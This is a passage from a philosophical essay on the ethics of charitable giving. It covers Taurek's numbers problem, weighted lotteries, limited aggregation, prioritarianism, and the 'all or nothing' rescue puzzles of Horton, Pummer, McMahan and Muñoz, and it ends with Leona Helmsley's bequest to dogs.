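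Doggett explains the argument with a smaller case. Alan needs a whole dose of medicine, and Bob and Christine need half each. If Alan were the only patient, you would have to save him. If you had to choose between Alan and Bob, their claims would balance and you could save either. When Christine joins Bob, it seems that something should change. If you could still choose Alan, Christine could complain that you were deciding as if she weren't there. So her claim must count, and it breaks the tie between Alan and Bob. In Taurek's case, David's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four break the tie.

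In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Michael Otsuka objects that this argument relies on the combined claims of different people, which Scanlon's theory excludes. Christine's claim alone is only as strong as Alan's, so it can tip the scales only by adding its weight to Bob's.

Doggett objects that Christine does make a difference even if you are free to save Alan, because you may now save her, and you must save her if you save Bob. Suppose a fourth patient, Diane, joins Bob and Christine. Someone who believes in saving the larger group would still save that group, and nobody accuses them of ignoring Diane. Christine can still complain that she makes the wrong kind of difference, but then she is assuming that numbers should decide.

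Iwao Hirose defends the argument without combining people's claims. Saving only Alan and saving only Bob are equally good. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Christine and worse for nobody. So saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Alan. Brooks objects in *Saving the Greatest Number* that you can't choose to save only Bob, so that outcome can't be part of the comparison. This objection is weak because we often compare what happened with things nobody could have brought about.

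Taurek has a better reply, which is to deny that saving Alan and saving Bob are equally good and say only that neither is better. If two things are exactly equal, improving one makes it better than the other, but if they are on a par, like the charity and the television in the argument about giving under uncertainty, an improvement may not be enough to do that. This avoids contradiction, but Taurek then has to say that even a whole extra life, or forty-nine extra lives, is not enough to make one option better.

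### Coin, lottery or the larger group

Jens Timmermann, a different philosopher from the Timmerman who imagined Lisa and the ponds, proposed a compromise in 2004. You hold a lottery in which each of the six patients has a one in six chance of winning, and you save the winner. If the winner is one of the five, there is enough of the drug for the other four, so you must save them too. Each of the five therefore has a five in six chance of surviving, and David has a one in six chance.

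The last column of the table gives the chance of survival for someone who knows they will be one of the six but doesn't know which.

| Rule | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved | Chance before anyone knows their place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 | 50% |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 4.3 | 72% |
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 5 | 83% |

If none of the six knew whether they would be the one or among the five, all would choose the rule of saving the five, as Taurek's islanders would. Once David knows that he is the one who needs the whole dose, he will prefer a coin toss between himself and the five. Otsuka's *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000) gives the case for the coin toss, which is that saving the larger group leaves David no chance. A weighted lottery gives him a small chance and still takes the size of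 the groups into account.

Scanlon replies that the lottery is unnecessary. If we have taken full account of David's claim and found the claims on the other side stronger, there is no reason to leave the decision to chance. Christine's need is a reason to save her, which is different from a reason to give her a lottery ticket. Someone who thinks fairness requires more than weighing claims will still want David to have a chance. But giving David a one in six chance exposes each of the others to a one in six risk of death.

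Some philosophers take positions between a duty to save the five and complete indifference. Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that numbers can matter without always requiring us to save the greater number. Véronique Munoz-Dardé distinguishes a duty from a reason that merely makes an action intelligible. The number of people can explain why someone would save two rather than one, even if they had no duty to do so. On her view, a donor has a good reason to choose the charity that saves more people but does nothing wrong by choosing the other.

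### One donor with $5,000 and another with $100,000

These disputes affect a large donor more than a small one. With $100,000, a donor can save one person through charity A or twenty through charity B. Taurek would see no reason to prefer B, so he must reject both the comparative claim and the efficiency duty. Under a weighted lottery, the donor would have a 20 in 21 chance of giving to B, and would do nothing wrong by giving to A if A won. If Parfit, Kamm or Scanlon is right, the efficiency duty survives, and anyone who gives the money must give it to B unless something else favours A.

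A $5,000 gift prevents, on average, a twentieth of a death through A and one death through B. It can save the life of one of B's patients, but it can give one of A's patients at most about a one in twenty chance of survival. Comparing these two people one to one favours B, without adding up different people's losses. A follower of Taurek with no tie to either group could therefore give the $5,000 to B, though he would probably let a donor with a friend among A's patients choose A.

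Taurek's argument is also compatible with a demanding duty to give, because he deliberately sets aside whether you may help nobody. Someone could agree with Singer about how much people must give and with Taurek that they may choose whom to save. Taurek also does not object to choosing the larger rescue when it includes everyone the smaller one would save, because then nobody loses by it.

A donor who doubts that numbers count can still accept a narrow duty to give efficiently. Pummer notes that his argument doesn't depend on counting lives, since it requires only that some options do much more good than others. Suppose two charities could help the same blind patients at the same price, one by restoring their sight and the other by giving them white canes. The first is better for every patient, so even Taurek could prefer it.

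### One death and many headaches

Most people think that numbers count when everyone would lose the same amount, but are less sure when some would lose far more than others. If losses of any size could be added up, curing enough headaches would be more important than saving a life. Health economists' usual unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), allows this kind of adding. If a child's death counts as 60 DALYs, the total is the same when 60,000 people each lose the equivalent of about nine hours of healthy life.

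Limited aggregation is the view that we may add up smaller losses only if each is serious enough compared with the largest loss at stake. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, gives the example that preventing many cases of paraplegia can outweigh saving one life, but preventing lost fingers cannot, however many there are. Alex Voorhoeve explains the difference by what a person may choose for themselves. It would be wrong for you to save your own finger rather than a stranger's life, so your finger shouldn't count against that life when someone else is choosing.

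Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every view of this kind leads to an unacceptable result. In Hart's hospital version of the problem, four lost limbs matter as much as one death, so five outweigh it. Four lost fingers matter as much as one case of paraplegia, but no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death.

Suppose ward A has one dying patient, while in ward B a thousand people will each lose a finger. You decide to send your doctors to ward A. Before they leave, a hundred people facing paraplegia arrive in ward A, and five people who will each lose a limb arrive in ward B. On some versions of limited aggregation, you should now send the doctors to ward B, because the five lost limbs outweigh the death and the thousand lost fingers outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia. This is absurd, because ward A has gained more patients than ward B, and its new patients are in worse condition.

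Other versions avoid this result and keep the doctors in ward A, but have trouble when we divide the patients differently. They imply that you should save the five limbs over the dying patient, and the thousand fingers over the hundred cases of paraplegia. Yet if the hospital put the limb and finger patients in one ward and the dying patient and the paraplegia patients in another, these versions imply that you should save the second ward.

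Hart agrees that the first result would be fatal, but shows that a limited aggregationist can avoid it. He thinks no limited aggregationist can avoid the second, but that they can live with it. Hart compares the wards with football teams. One team may have the better player in every position and still lose, because the other side's players work well together. Patients' claims also affect one another. A lost finger counts against paraplegia, but stops counting when somebody in the same choice is dying.

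If Hart is right, the way a foundation organises its decisions can change which charities it should support. A foundation with one budget for saving lives and another for raising incomes might pay for a project that raises thousands of incomes slightly. If it merged the budgets, it might have to reject the same project, because the money could now save dying children instead. Donors can nearly always give to a charity that saves lives, so if they treat all their options as one choice, they should never support a charity that gives small benefits to many people while money can still prevent deaths.

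GiveWell adds up benefits of different sizes when it weighs higher incomes against deaths prevented. A limited aggregationist could accept this where each person's gain is large, such as doubling the spending of someone who can't feed their family. They would find it harder to accept the value GiveWell gives to deworming, which it expects to raise each person's later income only slightly. Even if deworming did more good in total than a malaria charity, they could say that the malaria charity should come first.

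Malaria nets can also look like a small benefit. On GiveWell's figures for Nigeria, a net campaign lowers the risk of dying for each young child it reaches by only about one in 290. If we compare only how much each person can expect to gain beforehand, we might have to spend $1 million on saving one patient who would otherwise certainly die, rather than on nets. That seems wrong, because about 170 more children will die if nobody pays for the nets, and each of them will lose as much as the patient would, even though nobody can say in advance who they are.

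Limited aggregationists can therefore accept the efficiency duty between charities that prevent deaths, but not where one charity ranks higher only because many minor benefits are added together. They may still accept the comparative claim in those cases. Parfit suggests that leaving the most urgent claim unmet doesn't always lead to the worse outcome. A donor could believe that a million headaches are worse than one death and still think they must save the life.

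### Priority to the worst off

Parfit also offers a different explanation of why many small harms don't outweigh a large one. We may be giving priority to whoever would otherwise be worst off, usually the person who faces the large harm. To separate the two explanations, he compares saving one person with arthritis from going blind with saving many blind people from getting arthritis. Anyone we don't help will be both blind and arthritic, so the one person would be no worse off than each of the many. If we would help the many in this case, it was concern for the worst off that made us favor the person facing the large harm in the others.

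Giving priority to the worst off can conflict with choosing by cost-effectiveness, because the worst off may live far from roads and clinics. Hupfer (2024), in *Inefficient Charity*, argues that effective altruists assume that helping the neediest people will do the most good, even though those people may be the hardest to reach efficiently. Hupfer proposes an "Inefficiency Principle" based on capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. Under this principle, efficiency has less moral weight when we help people who lack basic capabilities than when we help people who lack only more complex ones. Eating enough is presumably a basic capability, and studying at a university a complex one.

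Suppose $100,000 would save twenty children in towns near a road, or ten in poorer villages that aid workers can reach only by boat. Hupfer's principle weakens the case for the towns. But the children in the towns will also die without help, and a dead child has no capabilities. To choose the villages, a donor must think that saving a village child matters more than twice as much as saving a child from the towns. To choose charity A over charity B on the same grounds, they would have to think that saving one child mattered more than twenty times as much as saving another. Hupfer still gives efficiency some weight, so a donor could follow the principle and choose the towns.

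*Prioritarianism and Humanitarianism* (2018) argues that humanitarian organisations should give more weight to doing the most good than to helping the worst off. It first argues that the reasoning behind John Rawls's difference principle doesn't apply to these organisations. Rawls held that a society's institutions may allow inequalities only if these benefit its worst-off members. As Parfit notes, Rawls would not have applied this principle to individuals.

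The conflict is also less common than it may seem. A programme can prevent more deaths where more people are dying, so saving a life sometimes costs less where need is great. GiveWell estimates, for example, that malaria medicine saves lives more cheaply in Borno, the centre of a long insurgency in Nigeria, than in Togo. Parfit thinks we should decide who is worst off by asking whose whole life would have gone worst, counting past as well as future suffering. A child who dies of malaria at two has had far less than a poor adult of sixty, so on that view, someone who gives priority to the worst off has a further reason to pay for nets.

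Hupfer's principle therefore does little to weaken the efficiency duty when a donor is choosing between an opera house and a malaria charity, since both efficiency and need favour the malaria charity. It weakens the duty more when both charities help people who lack the basics and one costs somewhat more. One donor who chooses the towns does little to harm the villages, but if every donor makes the same choice each year, nobody will ever help the villages. Hupfer similarly argues in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* that longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, may neglect people who need help now if they repeatedly put future people first. A large fund could set aside part of its budget for the villages, but every $100,000 it moved there would save ten children instead of twenty.

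## Two children in a collapsing building: may you save only one?

Someone who accepts that we should save more people rather than fewer may still find it strange to call saving fewer wrong when the rescuer was free to save no one. Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) illustrates this puzzle with a building about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both with the same injury to yourself.

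It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing both arms is too great a sacrifice to be morally required for strangers. It also seems wrong to save only one child. You would lose both arms whether you saved one child or both, so you would be letting the other child die for no good reason.

Suppose you dislike one of the children. You are willing to lose your arms to save the other, but you will not save both. That leaves doing nothing, which is permissible, and saving one child, which is wrong. If you have to choose between a permissible act and a wrong one, surely you ought to choose the permissible one, which here means letting both children die. Pummer, in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), quotes Horton's reaction: "Surely the best moral view would not discourage you from saving the one child."

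The efficiency duty faces the same puzzle if donations are enough like this rescue. Suppose our donor is willing to give $5,000 to charity A but not to charity B, which does twenty times as much good. Keeping the money is permissible and giving it to A is wrong, so it seems the donor ought to keep it.

### A stranger's arms, a child and a bird

Derek Parfit discussed choices like this decades earlier. The law professor Charles Fried had argued that if nobody could criticise you for refusing to perform either of two heroic rescues, nobody can criticise you for choosing one over the other. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1979) asks Fried to imagine that you could save either his life or his umbrella, with the same heroic sacrifice. You may refuse to save either, but you would deserve criticism if you saved the umbrella.

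In 1982 Parfit gave a simpler example, in which you can save one of a stranger's arms, both of them or neither. Saving one arm would require the same great sacrifice from you as saving both. Parfit thought that you may do nothing but may not save only one arm. In the umbrella case you must choose between two things of value, but here saving both arms includes saving the one, so nobody gains anything if you stop at one.

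In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit returns to the example and adds that saving one arm might still be heroic, though it would also be "perverse". If you could save only that arm, saving it would be better than doing nothing. But Parfit assumes that acting wrongly is always worse than acting permissibly, so he concludes that saving one arm becomes a worse choice than doing nothing once you can save both. This is very close to the conclusion that Horton can't accept.

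A second example from Parfit shows that the pattern doesn't depend on sacrifice. A woman can have no child, have a child with a mild disability, or have the same child without the disability. If she could not prevent the disability, having the child would not be wrong. If she can easily prevent it, she may still choose not to have a child, but she ought to prevent the disability if she has one. Her freedom to remain childless need not come from the burden of raising a child. Parfit suggests that if she has no child, there is nobody she has failed to benefit.

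Shelly Kagan's version, in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), takes place in a burning building. You go in and find a child and a caged bird. You need one hand to clear a path out, so you can carry only one of them, and you pick up the bird. Kagan thinks this is clearly wrong, even for someone who believes you had no duty to enter the building. Ordinary morality may let you put your own interests ahead of the greater good, but saving the bird instead of the child serves neither.

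Jeff McMahan, in *Doing Good and Doing the Best* (2018), explains the verdict by the order of events. The danger excused you from going in, but once you are inside you have already faced it, so it can't excuse you from saving the child. You would have the same duty if a crowd had thrown you into the building. Even a bird lover who dislikes people would have to take the child, because the bird's death is too small a loss to justify letting a child die.

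McMahan rejects as specious the complaint that it is unfair if, of everyone at the fire, only the person who saved something has done wrong. The person inside could have saved the child at no further risk, whereas the onlookers would have had to risk their lives.

### Arm Donor

In Kagan's case you take the risk before you choose whom to save, while a donor can decide whether and where to give at the same moment. Pummer therefore uses a case in which you make both choices at once. In Arm Donor, one runaway train is heading towards a stranger stuck on track A, and another towards a hundred strangers on track B. You can stop either train by putting your arm on its track, but the tracks are twenty feet apart, so you don't have time to stop both. Pummer asks us to assume that losing an arm is a large enough sacrifice that you may refuse, whether it would save one person or a hundred.

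He uses the case to argue against what he calls the Common Assumption, that if you are free not to help at all, you are also free to choose which helpful act to perform. In Arm Donor you may do nothing or save the hundred. But it seems wrong to give up your arm to save the one, because you could have saved the hundred by giving up the same arm. If so, you are free to decide whether to help but not where, and the Common Assumption is false.

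To show that this isn't just a reaction to one odd case, Pummer offers a general principle, the weak version of Avoid Gratuitous Worseness. It forbids you to do something much worse than an alternative that would require no greater sacrifice from you, when everything else is equal. The principle rules out saving only the one, but it doesn't rule out doing nothing, because you would lose an arm by saving the hundred.

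The principle is called weak because it applies only when the better act requires no extra sacrifice. It doesn't cover saving two people rather than one if you would lose another finger to save the second. Readers who doubt that the number of people saved matters can replace the lives on the tracks with other benefits.

Even so, the principle may cover too much. Suppose it would be much better to bring many happy people into existence, and you could do this without sacrificing anything. Many of us think you could still refuse without doing wrong. Pummer is willing to restrict the principle to cases where the worse act fails to give a significant benefit to existing people who aren't very well off, or fails to protect them from serious harm. This restriction doesn't affect the argument about trains or about charities that save lives.

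The last step goes from losing arms to giving money. Unless helping people by giving money is special, there must also be cases in which a donor may keep a sum but may not give it to just any charity. Pummer argues that the donor's ownership of the money doesn't change this. He imagines someone who enjoys helping others so much that giving away $1,000 to save a life would be no sacrifice overall. Most of us would think it wrong for this person to keep the money, though they own it. Even if giving the $1,000 would be a real sacrifice, owning it doesn't seem to justify using it to save one stranger instead of a hundred. Thomas Sinclair argues in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* (2018) that the step from rescues to donations fails.

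Some readers will object earlier, because they think you *must* give an arm to save a hundred people. For them, both doing nothing and saving the one are wrong, so the case can't show that you can be free to decide whether to help without being free to decide where. They could replace the hundred with three people, or the arm with something worse. Only someone who thinks no sacrifice is ever too great, such as a strict consequentialist, will find that no version works.

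### How one more option can make an act wrong

Many people first respond to Arm Donor by asking how it can be wrong to give up an arm for a stranger when it isn't wrong to stand and watch. Pummer thinks this response seems convincing only if we compare those two acts and forget about the hundred people. If there were nobody on track B, saving the person on track A would be admirable. With a hundred people there, saving the one means refusing to do much more good for the same sacrifice.

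The bystander also lets the hundred die, but can say to them, "I would have lost my arm." The person who saves the one can't say this, because they lost an arm anyway. They might truthfully say that they couldn't save everybody, but that doesn't explain why they saved the one instead of the hundred.

This doesn't make the rescuer a worse person than the bystander. We usually judge people by what they were prepared to do for others, and by that standard someone who loses an arm to save a stranger has done far better than someone who watches. The efficiency duty is much easier to believe if we judge the act separately from the person, since otherwise it seems to imply that we should praise a miser and condemn a generous donor who chose badly.

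### Will donors just stop giving?

A donor who learns that it is wrong to give to charity A, and not wrong to keep the money, may decide to keep it. Bernard Williams made a similar complaint about Singer's argument, predicting that it would make people resentful and less concerned about others. Pummer replies that a claim can be true even if believing it has bad effects. He also doubts that readers will react this way, though he has no evidence.

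He adds that the overall effect could be good even if most donors stopped giving. Twenty donors who each give $5,000 to A together prevent one death. If one of them switches to B and the other nineteen stop giving, the group still prevents one death. If two switch and eighteen stop, it prevents two. This result depends on B doing twenty times as much good as A. If B did only three times as much, the donations would do less good overall unless at least a third of the donors switched.

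A harder objection is that Pummer's view *permits* a donor to switch from giving to A to giving nothing. The person A would have helped then loses that help, and on his view the donor has done nothing wrong. Pummer offers two replies without choosing between them.

He could accept that the switch is permissible but criticise the donor's character. Some philosophers say the same about someone who diverts a runaway train from five people onto a track where it will kill one, and does so only because they hate that one person. Diverting the train may be permissible, but the motive shows something ugly about them. A donor who keeps $5,000 merely to avoid the wrong of giving it to A would also act permissibly but for a bad reason.

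Or he could revise the view so that you may keep the money only if you have an appropriate reason, such as wanting to avoid the sacrifice. A donor who doesn't mind parting with $5,000, and keeps it only to escape the duty, would then be acting wrongly and should give it to B. In her work on conditional obligations, Tina Rulli gives a similar answer to what she calls the "easy exemption objection", that people can escape a duty of the form "if you help, help well" simply by not helping.

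The revised view seems better for donors who are trying to exploit a loophole, because the cost of giving excused them and they don't care about that cost. But it doesn't help with someone like Horton's rescuer, who isn't looking for an excuse but won't save the second child. It leaves open whether that person should save one child or none.

### Horton's answer: you were willing to lose your arms

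Horton's solution is that whether you may do nothing depends on what you are willing to sacrifice. If you aren't willing to lose your arms to save either child, you may do nothing. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, you must save both, and if you refuse to save both, you should at least save one. According to McMahan, the reasoning is that you must be able to justify your choice to the people it affects. You can't justify leaving the second child by pointing to the loss of your arms if you were willing to lose them anyway.

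Horton allows an exception for people with good enough agent-relative reasons. For example, a father who would give his arms to save his daughter presumably doesn't have to save two strangers instead, because he has a special reason to put her first. Disliking one of the children is not such a reason.

Horton's view gives the right advice to the person who will save only one child, but it also implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond duty. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is willing to die for them, since he does it. On Horton's view, anyone willing to make a sacrifice must make it, so the soldier only does his duty. The same applies to everyone who gives money at some cost to themselves.

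Horton accepts this and holds that the willingness itself is supererogatory. Nobody has to be willing to die on a grenade, so the soldier went beyond duty by being willing. This fits with heroes often saying that they only did what they had to. But most of us think the soldier could still have changed his mind at the last moment without doing wrong.

Pummer makes this worry more precise. Suppose the children are in such obvious danger that you are willing to lose your arms to save them, but you love your arms so much that you are also willing to let the children die to keep them. You do nothing, though you remain willing to help. A second person in the same situation was never willing to help and also does nothing. On Horton's view, you acted wrongly and the second person did not. It seems odd that a scrooge should be held to a lower standard than someone who was willing to help.

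People might reasonably disagree about this, but it is hard to believe that you could have escaped the duty just by being more selfish. We sometimes expect more of those who care more, and a person who was ready to help may feel guiltier afterwards, but feeling guiltier doesn't show that they had a greater duty.

### Pummer's answer: the next best thing

Horton and consequentialists avoid the puzzle by denying, at least in some cases, that you may do nothing. Pummer instead rejects the rule that produces the puzzle. The rule applies when two of your options are permissible and a third is wrong. It says that if you aren't going to take one of the permissible options, you ought to take the other rather than the wrong one.

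The rule works well in many ordinary cases. For example, you could say something nice to a colleague, say nothing, or say something nasty. Saying something nasty is wrong, so if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing. Pummer thinks we have generalised too quickly from cases like this one, and he gives a counterexample.

In Hot Death, one button saves a hundred children. Another saves the same hundred and also prevents one more child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony, so you may refuse to press either. Pressing the first would be wrong, because pressing the second is no worse for you. But suppose you aren't going to press the second. The rule then implies that you ought not to press the first either, so you ought to let a hundred children die because you won't also save a foot. That is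 absurd, so the rule must be false.

The two cases differ in why the wrong option is wrong. A nasty remark is worse than silence, so it remains the worse choice even if you have ruled out being nice. Pressing the lesser button is wrong only because the other button is better, and it is still far better than doing nothing. If you have ruled out the better button, you have no reason to let the hundred children die instead.

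Pummer therefore proposes a conditional permission. If you aren't going to save both children from the collapsing building, you may save one or do nothing. A murderer who is going to kill someone anyway ought to do it gently, but a gentle murder is still wrong. Similarly, saving only one child is wrong because you could have saved both, but that doesn't mean you should have saved nobody.

The view also applies when there are more options. Suppose you could save one, two or three children, and would lose your arms in each case. You ought to save all three or none. If you won't save all three, you may save two or none, but not only one, since you would have no excuse for leaving the second child.

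However, an option you refuse can still affect what you may do. Suppose that by giving up both your arms you could save either a child's left arm, or that arm and another child's life. If you could save only the arm, you might be free to make this unequal exchange, since people may sometimes put a stranger's interests above their own. But if the same sacrifice could also save a life, saving only the arm may be so disrespectful to the other child that it would be worse than doing nothing. Pummer's view then allows that you ought to do nothing if you refuse to save the life.

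This is probably the hardest part of the view to apply. Saving only one of Horton's children also shows disrespect to the child you leave behind, but Pummer thinks it is still a heroic rescue and better than doing nothing. When the smaller rescue does much less good, we have to judge whether that good outweighs the disrespect. Few people would think it does if the rescuer lost both arms to save an umbrella, but many cases will fall between these two.

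### McMahan's answer: wrong but not impermissible

McMahan thinks there is no puzzle if you can save the children one after the other. Suppose you lose your arms saving the first child and could then save the second without further harm to yourself. Saving the first child wasn't wrong, because you had to do that to save both, but leaving the second to die is. Even if you meant from the start to save only one, your first act was permissible because you could still have saved the other.

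This doesn't help if you must choose once, between saving one child and saving both. McMahan imagines a racist who can save a white person, or save both her and a black person, at the same sacrifice to himself, which is so great that he is permitted to save no one. He would make the sacrifice to save the white person, but would rather let both people die than save the black person. He ought to stop being a racist, but he can't get rid of lifelong attitudes in an emergency. If saving only the white person is forbidden, morality seems to require him to let her die. McMahan can't believe that an innocent person should have to die because of the racist's attitudes.

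McMahan proposes that the racist acts "wrongly, but not impermissibly" if he saves only the white person. This is wrong because he ought to save both, but not impermissible because letting both die would be permissible and saving one is better. McMahan admits that this may be incoherent, since most people use "wrong" and "impermissible" to mean the same thing.

Pummer thinks conditional permissions explain everything McMahan wants to say, without the strange new category. We can say that saving only the white person is simply wrong, but that the racist may do it if he isn't going to save both. This seems clearer, because it leaves the racist with no defence against the complaint of the black person he left to die, without giving him a reason to abandon the white person as well.

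McMahan also points out that similar reasoning could excuse too much. Suppose you can rescue someone from an attacker in two equally effective ways, each requiring a great sacrifice, but one would needlessly injure the attacker. If any rescue is better than none, the harmful rescue might not seem impermissible either. Yet most people think it is forbidden to harm someone needlessly, even during a rescue you didn't have to attempt. Calling the harmful rescue wrong, though not impermissible, makes this result easier to accept, but probably not enough.

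### Muñoz's answer: two scales

Horton, Parfit and many others assume that a wrong act is always worse than a permissible one. Daniel Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, thinks they are picturing morality as a test with a single pass mark, where we rank our options from worst to best and those above the mark are permissible. If doing nothing passes, saving one child must pass too, because it is better. So no single pass mark can fit the view most of us hold about the collapsing building, that we may do nothing but may not save only one child.

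Muñoz weighs acts on two scales, one for reasons and one for prerogatives. Reasons count in favour of an act, while a *prerogative* justifies an act without counting in its favour. You have a strong prerogative not to sacrifice your arms, so you may keep them even though it would be better to save the children. Ryan Davis uses a similar distinction, between justifying and requiring reasons, to argue that we owe strangers nothing, but Muñoz uses his to explain why some ways of helping are wrong.

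An act is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh the combined reasons and prerogative for that act. Muñoz illustrates this with invented numbers.

| | Reasons for it | Prerogative | Total | Strongest reasons for an alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 (save both) | Permissible |
| Save one child | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 (save both) | Wrong |
| Save both children | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 (save one) | Permissible |

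Saving one child has a total of 5 in its favour, against 1 for doing nothing, but it is wrong because nothing justifies choosing it over saving both. If you could not save both, saving one would be permissible because 5 is greater than 1. Adding an option can therefore make an act wrong without changing the act or the reasons for it. Muñoz writes in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, "A right not to sacrifice doesn't entail a right to waste your sacrifice!"

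A puzzle from Frances Kamm shows that the numbers are a simplification. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you could save someone's life, but you would lose your arms. You may either keep your promise or break it to save the person. You may also do nothing rather than lose your arms, but you may not break your promise in order to do nothing. If doing nothing always came with a prerogative worth 10, you could use it to justify breaking the promise.

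Muñoz concludes that prerogatives are comparative. You have a prerogative to do nothing rather than attempt the rescue, because you would lose your arms, but you have none to do nothing rather than have lunch, which requires no sacrifice. If you do attempt the rescue, you would lose your arms whether you saved one child or both, so that loss can't justify saving only one. If this is right, a donor's freedom to keep $5,000 means they don't have to give it up, but it doesn't give them the same freedom to choose between two $5,000 gifts if they care equally about both.

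Seth Lazar and Christian Barry, whose explanation is closer to Parfit's, think that being able to save the second child creates a new moral reason against saving only one, which makes this choice worse than doing nothing. Muñoz replies that this doesn't work for Kamm's puzzle. Once you have made the promise, doing nothing and saving the person both break it, so the promise should count equally against both, yet only doing nothing becomes wrong. Lazar and Barry's explanation also has trouble with Hot Death, since it is very hard to believe that saving a hundred children becomes worse than saving none just because you could have saved a foot as well.

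Muñoz's idea also explains some cases that don't involve rescues. Suppose Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You may keep your money, but it seems wrong to offer it to him only if he works in your sweatshop for a hundred days, sixteen hours a day, even though Bob would prefer that to going blind. Muñoz thinks you have a right not to deal with Bob, but not a right to exploit him. He admits that the comparison is incomplete. Saving both children requires no more sacrifice than saving one, but if you gave Bob the money, you would lose all the work he would have done, so something else must explain why you may not exploit him.

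*Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* extends the two-scale approach to people who won't do the best thing. It treats "if you aren't going to save both" as narrowing the set of options, then weighs requiring reasons against justifying ones. On Muñoz's numbers, someone who has ruled out saving both may choose either remaining option, as Pummer thinks.

### The verdicts compared

The last column gives each view's advice to someone who could save both children but is not going to.

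| View | Save nobody | Save one | Save both | If you refuse to save both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Wrong | Wrong | Required | Save one |
| Parfit | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | Saving nobody is the better choice |
| Horton, if you are willing to lose your arms | Wrong | Wrong | Required | Save one |
| Horton, if you are not willing | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | Save nobody |
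| Pummer | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | Save one or nobody |
| McMahan, if you can act only once | Permissible | Wrong but not impermissible | Permissible | Saving one is not forbidden |
| Muñoz | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | Saving one is better, but you may save nobody |

Horton's advice to an unwilling person is less harsh than it looks, because it discourages nobody who would have helped. Only Parfit's view favours letting both children die over a rescue that someone is prepared to perform, because he thinks wrong acts are always worse than permissible ones. Hot Death is a strong reason to give up that assumption. Someone who accepts the efficiency duty can then tell our donor that choosing A over B is wrong, without telling them to keep the $5,000 if they refuse to give it to B.

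## Leona Helmsley's bequest to dogs: does the duty reach ordinary giving?

Our donor has no personal tie to charity A or charity B, but many real donors care far more about one cause than about others. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner who died in August 2007, cared about dogs. Estimates of her estate ran from $3 billion to $8 billion, and she left nearly all of it to a charitable trust. Her 2003 mission statement told the trustees to pay for the care of dogs and for health care for poor people, especially children. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Rules Helmsley Trustees Not Bound by Donor's Instructions*, she replaced it in March 2004 with a version that left out health care for poor people. The new version told the trustees to spend the money on "purposes related to the provision of care for dogs" and then on any other charitable activities they chose.

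Other dogs got very little. The trustees asked a New York court how free they were to choose. In *Matter of Helmsley* (2009), Judge Webber ruled that the mission statement didn't bind them, because the trust's governing document left the choice to their "sole discretion". NBC News' *Helmsley estate* reports that their first grants totalled $136 million, of which $1 million went to dogs. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, got $25 million for a centre to study the electrical properties of cells and tissues. The ASPCA, the Humane Society and other animal charities went to court to get more for dogs, and lost in April 2011. UPI's *Animal charities denied Helmsley fortune* (2011) reports their complaint that the trust had by then given away $450 million, only $100,000 of it for dogs. That is less than the $1 million NBC News reported, so the charities presumably counted the grants differently.

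The trustees' actions don't settle whether Helmsley chose wrongly, since she wanted the money to go to dogs first. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life saved, just 1 per cent of a $5 billion fortune would save about 9,000 people. When a journalist asked Jeff McMahan about the bequest, he said that giving $2 million to one little dog was like burning the money in front of a group of poor people. Giving a fortune to dogs in general, he said, showed misplaced priorities at worst and was better than leaving it to heirs who were already rich. McMahan later called this answer naive. Finding homes for strays that might otherwise starve or be killed by cars is a good use of money, but the question was whether Helmsley was permitted to choose it when the same money could have done so much more for people.

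McMahan thinks Helmsley had a legal but not a moral right to most of her fortune, so her wishes about that part had no moral weight, and someone should have used it to do the most good. The duty to give efficiently matters for the rest, which he supposes she was free even to burn. Since she didn't have to give that money to anyone, could it be wrong to give it to dogs?

### A building with two entrances

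McMahan sympathises with effective altruism, but doubts that imagined rescues show Helmsley acted wrongly. In Derek Parfit's case, nobody is worse off if the rescuer saves both of a stranger's arms instead of one. But if Helmsley had given the money to poor people, the dogs would have lost their share, and she would have given up something she cared about.

Shelly Kagan's burning building case is a closer match, because the rescuer cannot save both the child and the bird. But McMahan thinks that even a bird lover in that case must save the child, because she has already taken the risk that would have excused her from going in.

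He then changes the building. The child is now near one entrance and the bird near another, and there is time to go in only once. The rescuer is permitted to stay outside, but she loves birds, so she runs in by the bird's entrance and saves the bird. Once she is inside, the child is out of reach. At no point could she have saved the child without taking on more risk, so the explanation of why she did wrong in Kagan's building doesn't apply here.

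McMahan argues that most donors choose a charity first and bear the cost when they give, so helping the people they passed over never becomes free for them. Helmsley, by contrast, hadn't given anything up when she chose dogs. He concludes that if donors have a duty to choose the most effective charity, it must have a different basis from the duty to save the child in Kagan's building.

Joe Horton's explanation of the collapsing building seems to avoid this difficulty because it depends on what people are willing to give up, not on what they have already lost. Horton extends it to charity in a principle called Optimific Altruism. As McMahan describes the position, someone who is willing to pay for a less effective gift must spend the same amount on the most effective one, unless they have a good enough agent-relative reason for their choice. McMahan replies that the rescuer's love of birds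 can't create a duty to save the child, since if she had cared less about birds, she would have stayed outside and had no such duty.

It seems strange that a duty to save a child could depend on which door the child is near. McMahan answers that the door matters because it determines how much the rescuer must risk. He considers whether effective altruists could arrange charitable giving so that donors chose a charity only after parting with their money, when they would have to choose the best one. But he doubts that it would be permissible to trick donors this way.

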